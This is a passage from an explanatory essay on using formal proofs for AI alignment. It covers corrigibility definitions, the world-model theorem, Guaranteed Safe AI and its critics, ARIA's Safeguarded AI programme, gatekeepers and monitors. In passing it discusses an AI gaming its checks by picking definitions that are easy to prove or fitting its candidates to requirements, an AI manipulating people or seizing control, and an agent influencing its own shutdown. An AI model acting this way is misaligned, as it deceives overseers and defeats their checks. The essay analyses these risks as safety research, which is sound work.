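Writing the list of requirements is itself conceptual research, and an AI that writes it can leave out the same things as an AI that writes the definition. It is safer for people to write the first version and for AI to suggest additions. People can consider a suggested requirement, such as "the agent must stay off", even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Stating the requirements in terms people already understand, such as orders and switching off, also helps them test a definition whose own concepts are unfamiliar.

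An AI may also choose candidate definitions because it is easy to prove things about them. If a definition counts no agent as obedient, any claim about all obedient agents is trivially true. A less obvious trick is to define obedience only for agents that never learn. Kambhamettu and colleagues similarly warn that training AI to make conjectures may favour routine consequences if it rewards only what the AI can prove, and implausible claims if it rewards only ambition. Testing a definition on one useful, well-behaved AI and one clearly bad one would have exposed Li's backwards definition, and would also block the crudest cases here.

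Trying many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose a list of requirements rules out 99% of inadequate definitions, and an AI tries a thousand inadequate ones and one good one. About ten of the inadequate ones will pass along with the good one, so a definition that passes is probably inadequate. People could keep some requirements secret until the AI has made its final choice. Each secret requirement can be used this way only once, because afterwards the AI can choose candidates to fit it.

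### How much time would people have?

Finding mistakes and settling on definitions take time. The mistake in the first natural latents proof went unnoticed for about eight weeks, and researchers have been trying to define corrigibility for more than a decade. AI can speed up the proofs and the search for counterexamples, but people still need time to consider what it finds and change their minds.

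How much time people have to check definitions depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that aligning it requires only slightly more research. If a new generation arrived every year, people could spend the months between generations reading its definitions, looking for counterexamples and discarding the bad ones before the next generation built on them. If one arrived every month, the next generation would already be using a definition before an eight-week review of it had finished.

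Research on making AI more capable may also speed up more than research on making it safe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives as one reason that many alignment tasks lack feedback that is both direct and safe. The most direct way to find out whether an AI is dangerous is to deploy it. Capability researchers, by contrast, can usually try something, watch it fail and try again. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay concluded that society would need laws or norms to slow capability research down. Carlsmith broadly agreed, and considers such restraint extremely important even if alignment research can be automated.

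There may also be no series of generations to learn from. Another commenter's main guess was that people will build superintelligence directly by inventing a new learning algorithm, much as they did with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games far better than any human. Carlsmith conceded that he might be too quick to assume a gradual path. If superintelligence were built directly, people would have to rely on whatever definitions and requirements they had already worked out.

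## Would a checked theorem say anything about a trained AI system?

Suppose researchers settle on a good definition in time, an AI proves a theorem about it, and everyone agrees that the Lean statement is faithful. The theorem still has hypotheses, and Lean doesn't check whether a particular machine meets them. Theorems about agents often assume at least one of these things, none of which people can take for granted in a neural network:

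- The agent is an ideal Bayesian, which gives every possibility a probability and updates it correctly on all the evidence.
- The agent already knows how its environment works.
- It has unlimited computing power, like the debaters in the original theory of AI debate.
- It has a goal that people can read off. Training a network adjusts billions of numbers, and none of them is labelled as the goal.

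*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a highly general AI safe in advance, except for "a fictitious AGI that can't really be implemented" because it would need far too much computation. The theorem about attention heads describes a component of real language models, so it avoids these assumptions, but it covers what one layer can compute and not what a model will do.

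### A theorem about competent agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that assumes less than most. The agent only has to accept goals from people and be good at achieving them; it doesn't have to be Bayesian or rational. Its choices alone are then enough to reconstruct how its environment works.

Suppose a robot can push a door as often as it likes, and each push opens the door with probability 0.7. Researchers give the robot a goal that covers 100 pushes and can be met in two ways. It can raise its left arm first and have the door open at most k times, or raise its right arm first and have the door open more than k times. A perfect robot raises its right arm for every k up to 69 and its left arm from 70 on, so researchers can work out the 0.7 from the k at which it switches arms. They can do the same for every other action and outcome.

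The error depends on two numbers. The depth n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, which is 201 here: the first move, then a push and a result 100 times. The failure rate δ means that the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With δ = 0.1, the estimate for the door is off by at most 0.05. For a fault that occurs on one push in a thousand, the error bound is 0.0033, more than three times the fault's probability. A robot could therefore meet the standard of competence and still treat the fault as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such rare events, which is a problem for safety because the rare events may be the disasters.

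Here are the theorem's main assumptions, and what people could do about each in a trained model:

| Assumption | Could people measure or enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states | Yes in a simulator; elsewhere only by describing the world coarsely |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Yes in a simulator; false wherever something can break for good |
| The environment's rules never change | Yes in a simulator; doubtful where people adapt to the agent |
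| The agent sees the whole state | Yes in a simulator; rarely true outside one |
| The agent is deterministic | Yes, by always taking the model's most probable output |
| The agent accepts goals of the required form | Developers can train for this, but must check that the model reads each goal as they meant it |
| Its failure rate is at most δ | Tests can estimate its success, but the best possible rate is usually unknown |

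The last row is awkward because the best possible success rate with the door depends on how often the door really opens, so anyone who can calculate that rate already knows what the theorem was supposed to show. The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is worse for safety work, because it rules out irreversible harm.

The conclusion is only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. It doesn't follow that the network stores this model in one place or uses it when the agent acts.

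### Proving that whole systems are safe

Some researchers want to build systems so that the assumptions hold. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose software that carries a proof that it meets a specification, and hardware that runs only software with such a proof. They give the example of a terrorist group that tries to use AI to make and release a virus. The AI would have to prove its designs safe, the chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesizer and drones would also require proofs before they operated. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

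They expect that these programs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. A network would discover how to do something, and AI tools would then turn its method into ordinary code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and Dafny, a language for verified programs, was used to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Replacing the trained network avoids the question of whether a theorem applies to it. But addition has a short exact specification, unlike much of what a language model does.

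*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a wider family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible.

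The paper ranks possible versions of each part. World models range from none, through models that experts have audited, to specifications that hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read. The examples differ most in how much of the world they have to model. Translating a program from one language to another requires modeling only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, while an AI that stabilizes the climate requires a model of the climate.

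A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps justifies a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that confidence is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that an AI could seize control only by reliably carrying out complicated plans. If such an AI is possible, the argument goes, then accurate enough models must be possible too. The theorem about competent agents gives this some support, since it shows that a model can be extracted from a competent agent. But the extracted model can leave out rare events, and people would still have to be able to understand and check it.

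### What the critics object to

Quinn Dougherty wrote *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* after four years of working with proof assistants and four or five failed attempts to solve alignment. Dougherty mainly argues that the gap between the world and the specification does more harm than the gap between the specification and the code, which is the only one formal verification closes. Dougherty adds that people can't write down what they care about in any specification language with good tools, and that companies that wait for proofs may lose to companies that ship products.

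Dougherty also objected that if an alien sent a gigabyte of formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, running it on a computer wouldn't oblige anyone to believe the result. The Lean community's quick acceptance of Alpöge's proof suggests otherwise, but specialists had already agreed on the statement being proved. There is no such agreement on specifications of safety, so the objection about how the specification relates to the world still stands.

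Andrew Dickson, one of the critics answered in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers proved that its onboard software had no internal design errors, but not that the lander would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't crash the software. Dickson expects proofs about AI to be similarly limited to simplified and uncertain models of the world. A model would also need good data about the world's starting conditions. And even with a proof about a DNA synthesizer, people would have to establish that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described.

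Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, engineers can prove that a machine won't overheat by showing that it stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact temperature. A model that allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ. Engineers then only have to prove that the backup can recover from any state the AI might put the system in over the next few steps. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to one machine.

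Ammann's most ambitious example is checking whether a virus is harmful, which critics had argued would require simulating a whole human body. She replies that one could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair would let it in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in an overapproximation. But HIV needs two different proteins on a cell to enter it, so a check of separate pairs would have to flag partial matches as well. Biologists would have to judge whether the check is sound, because a proof assistant can't.

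Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling biology this well is wildly beyond current science. He supports writing verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible", and adds that nobody would need a monitor if they believed in the guarantee. But when a guarantee states its assumptions, a monitor can watch for violations of them. A harder question in the same discussion is how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology, when one of the dangers is an AI that manipulates people. A model that allows people to react in any way would be sound, but hardly any conversation could be proved safe in it.

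Ammann largely concedes this. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and she says it isn't meant to solve agent foundations. She recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains, where the science is good.

### Where this work stands in 2026

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has become less ambitious about controlling AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched the programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a specification, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

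In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann, who was directing the programme by May 2026, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million from the cancelled part now pays for tools that help AI write and check formal models, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

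Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because much of the relevant world is software. An earlier American programme put verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles. They withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Verified software could make it harder for an AI to break into other computers, whatever the AI's goals are.

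ARIA also hopes to use certificates to verify systems that contain neural networks. One kind of certificate is a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches a safe resting state, which proves that the system will settle there. AI can search for such a quantity, and checking it is much easier than finding it. This can prove, for example, that a trained controller keeps a power grid stable, but only if the equations for the grid are right.

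For agents based on language models, progress is slower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specifications are the bottleneck, because AI translations into formal language are often well formed but unfaithful to the original meaning. Monitoring agents as they run is the only approach shown to be used in real products, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

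### Using a theorem that doesn't quite apply

A theorem can be useful without guaranteeing anything about a particular network. Impossibility results about idealized agents are especially likely to apply to real ones, because if an agent with unlimited computing power can't do something, a real one can't either. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every behaviour that complies with a policy once the behaviours are complex enough. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a similar limit for gatekeepers. These results rule out a gatekeeper that approves everything safe and nothing else. They still allow one that approves some safe actions and blocks everything else, which may be all people need.

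Theorems can also rule out incentives. The proof that an indifferent agent may press its own shutdown button was about an idealized agent. A trained agent might never think of doing this, but few people would want to rely on that.

Dropping an assumption can show how much a theorem depends on it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about competent agents to agents that see only part of their environment or act at random. For random agents, the failure rate δ must now be below ½, because an agent can toss a coin to decide which arm to raise and get at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the door. Below that limit, people can still extract a model from a random agent, but it is less accurate than one from a deterministic agent. The assumption that agents plan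 ahead matters much more. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its choices reveal nothing useful about the environment's probabilities.

People can also accept a theorem but disagree about whether the quantity it bounds is what makes alignment hard. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarizes theorems about how hard aligning an AI must be, even in the best case. A commenter suggested that a model already learns most of what it needs from its training text, so people would only have to point to the right part. The reply was that the lower bound still applies, because the model had to acquire that information during training. The commenter accepted this, but noted that 30 trillion words and word fragments contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier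 to acquire than others.

A theorem can also suggest an experiment. Richens and colleagues tried their extraction method on trained agents that badly violated the assumption about failure rates, and still recovered accurate models. They measured the *average* failure rate instead of requiring the rate to stay under a limit for every goal. As agents learned to handle deeper goals, the models' error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, much as the theorem predicts.

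Researchers have also tested the ideal Bayesian assumption on trained transformers. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. After one head, the probability that it is double-headed is 2/3, and after two it is 4/5. An ideal predictor needs only this probability to predict the next toss. The hypothesis is that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol will learn to encode such probabilities in its activations, so that a weighted sum of the activations can recover them.

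*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tests this with two artificial sources, each with hidden states, whose outputs influence each other. The training data included the symbols they exchanged but not the hidden states. Within a few hundred training steps, weighted sums of the transformer's activations began to match the ideal probabilities for both sources. By step 50,000, the match had an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is exact.

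The experimenters could measure this because they had built the sources and could calculate the right probabilities. Nobody knows what the hidden states behind ordinary text are. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that confirming the same interpretation for ordinary text would require labels and evaluation methods that don't yet exist.
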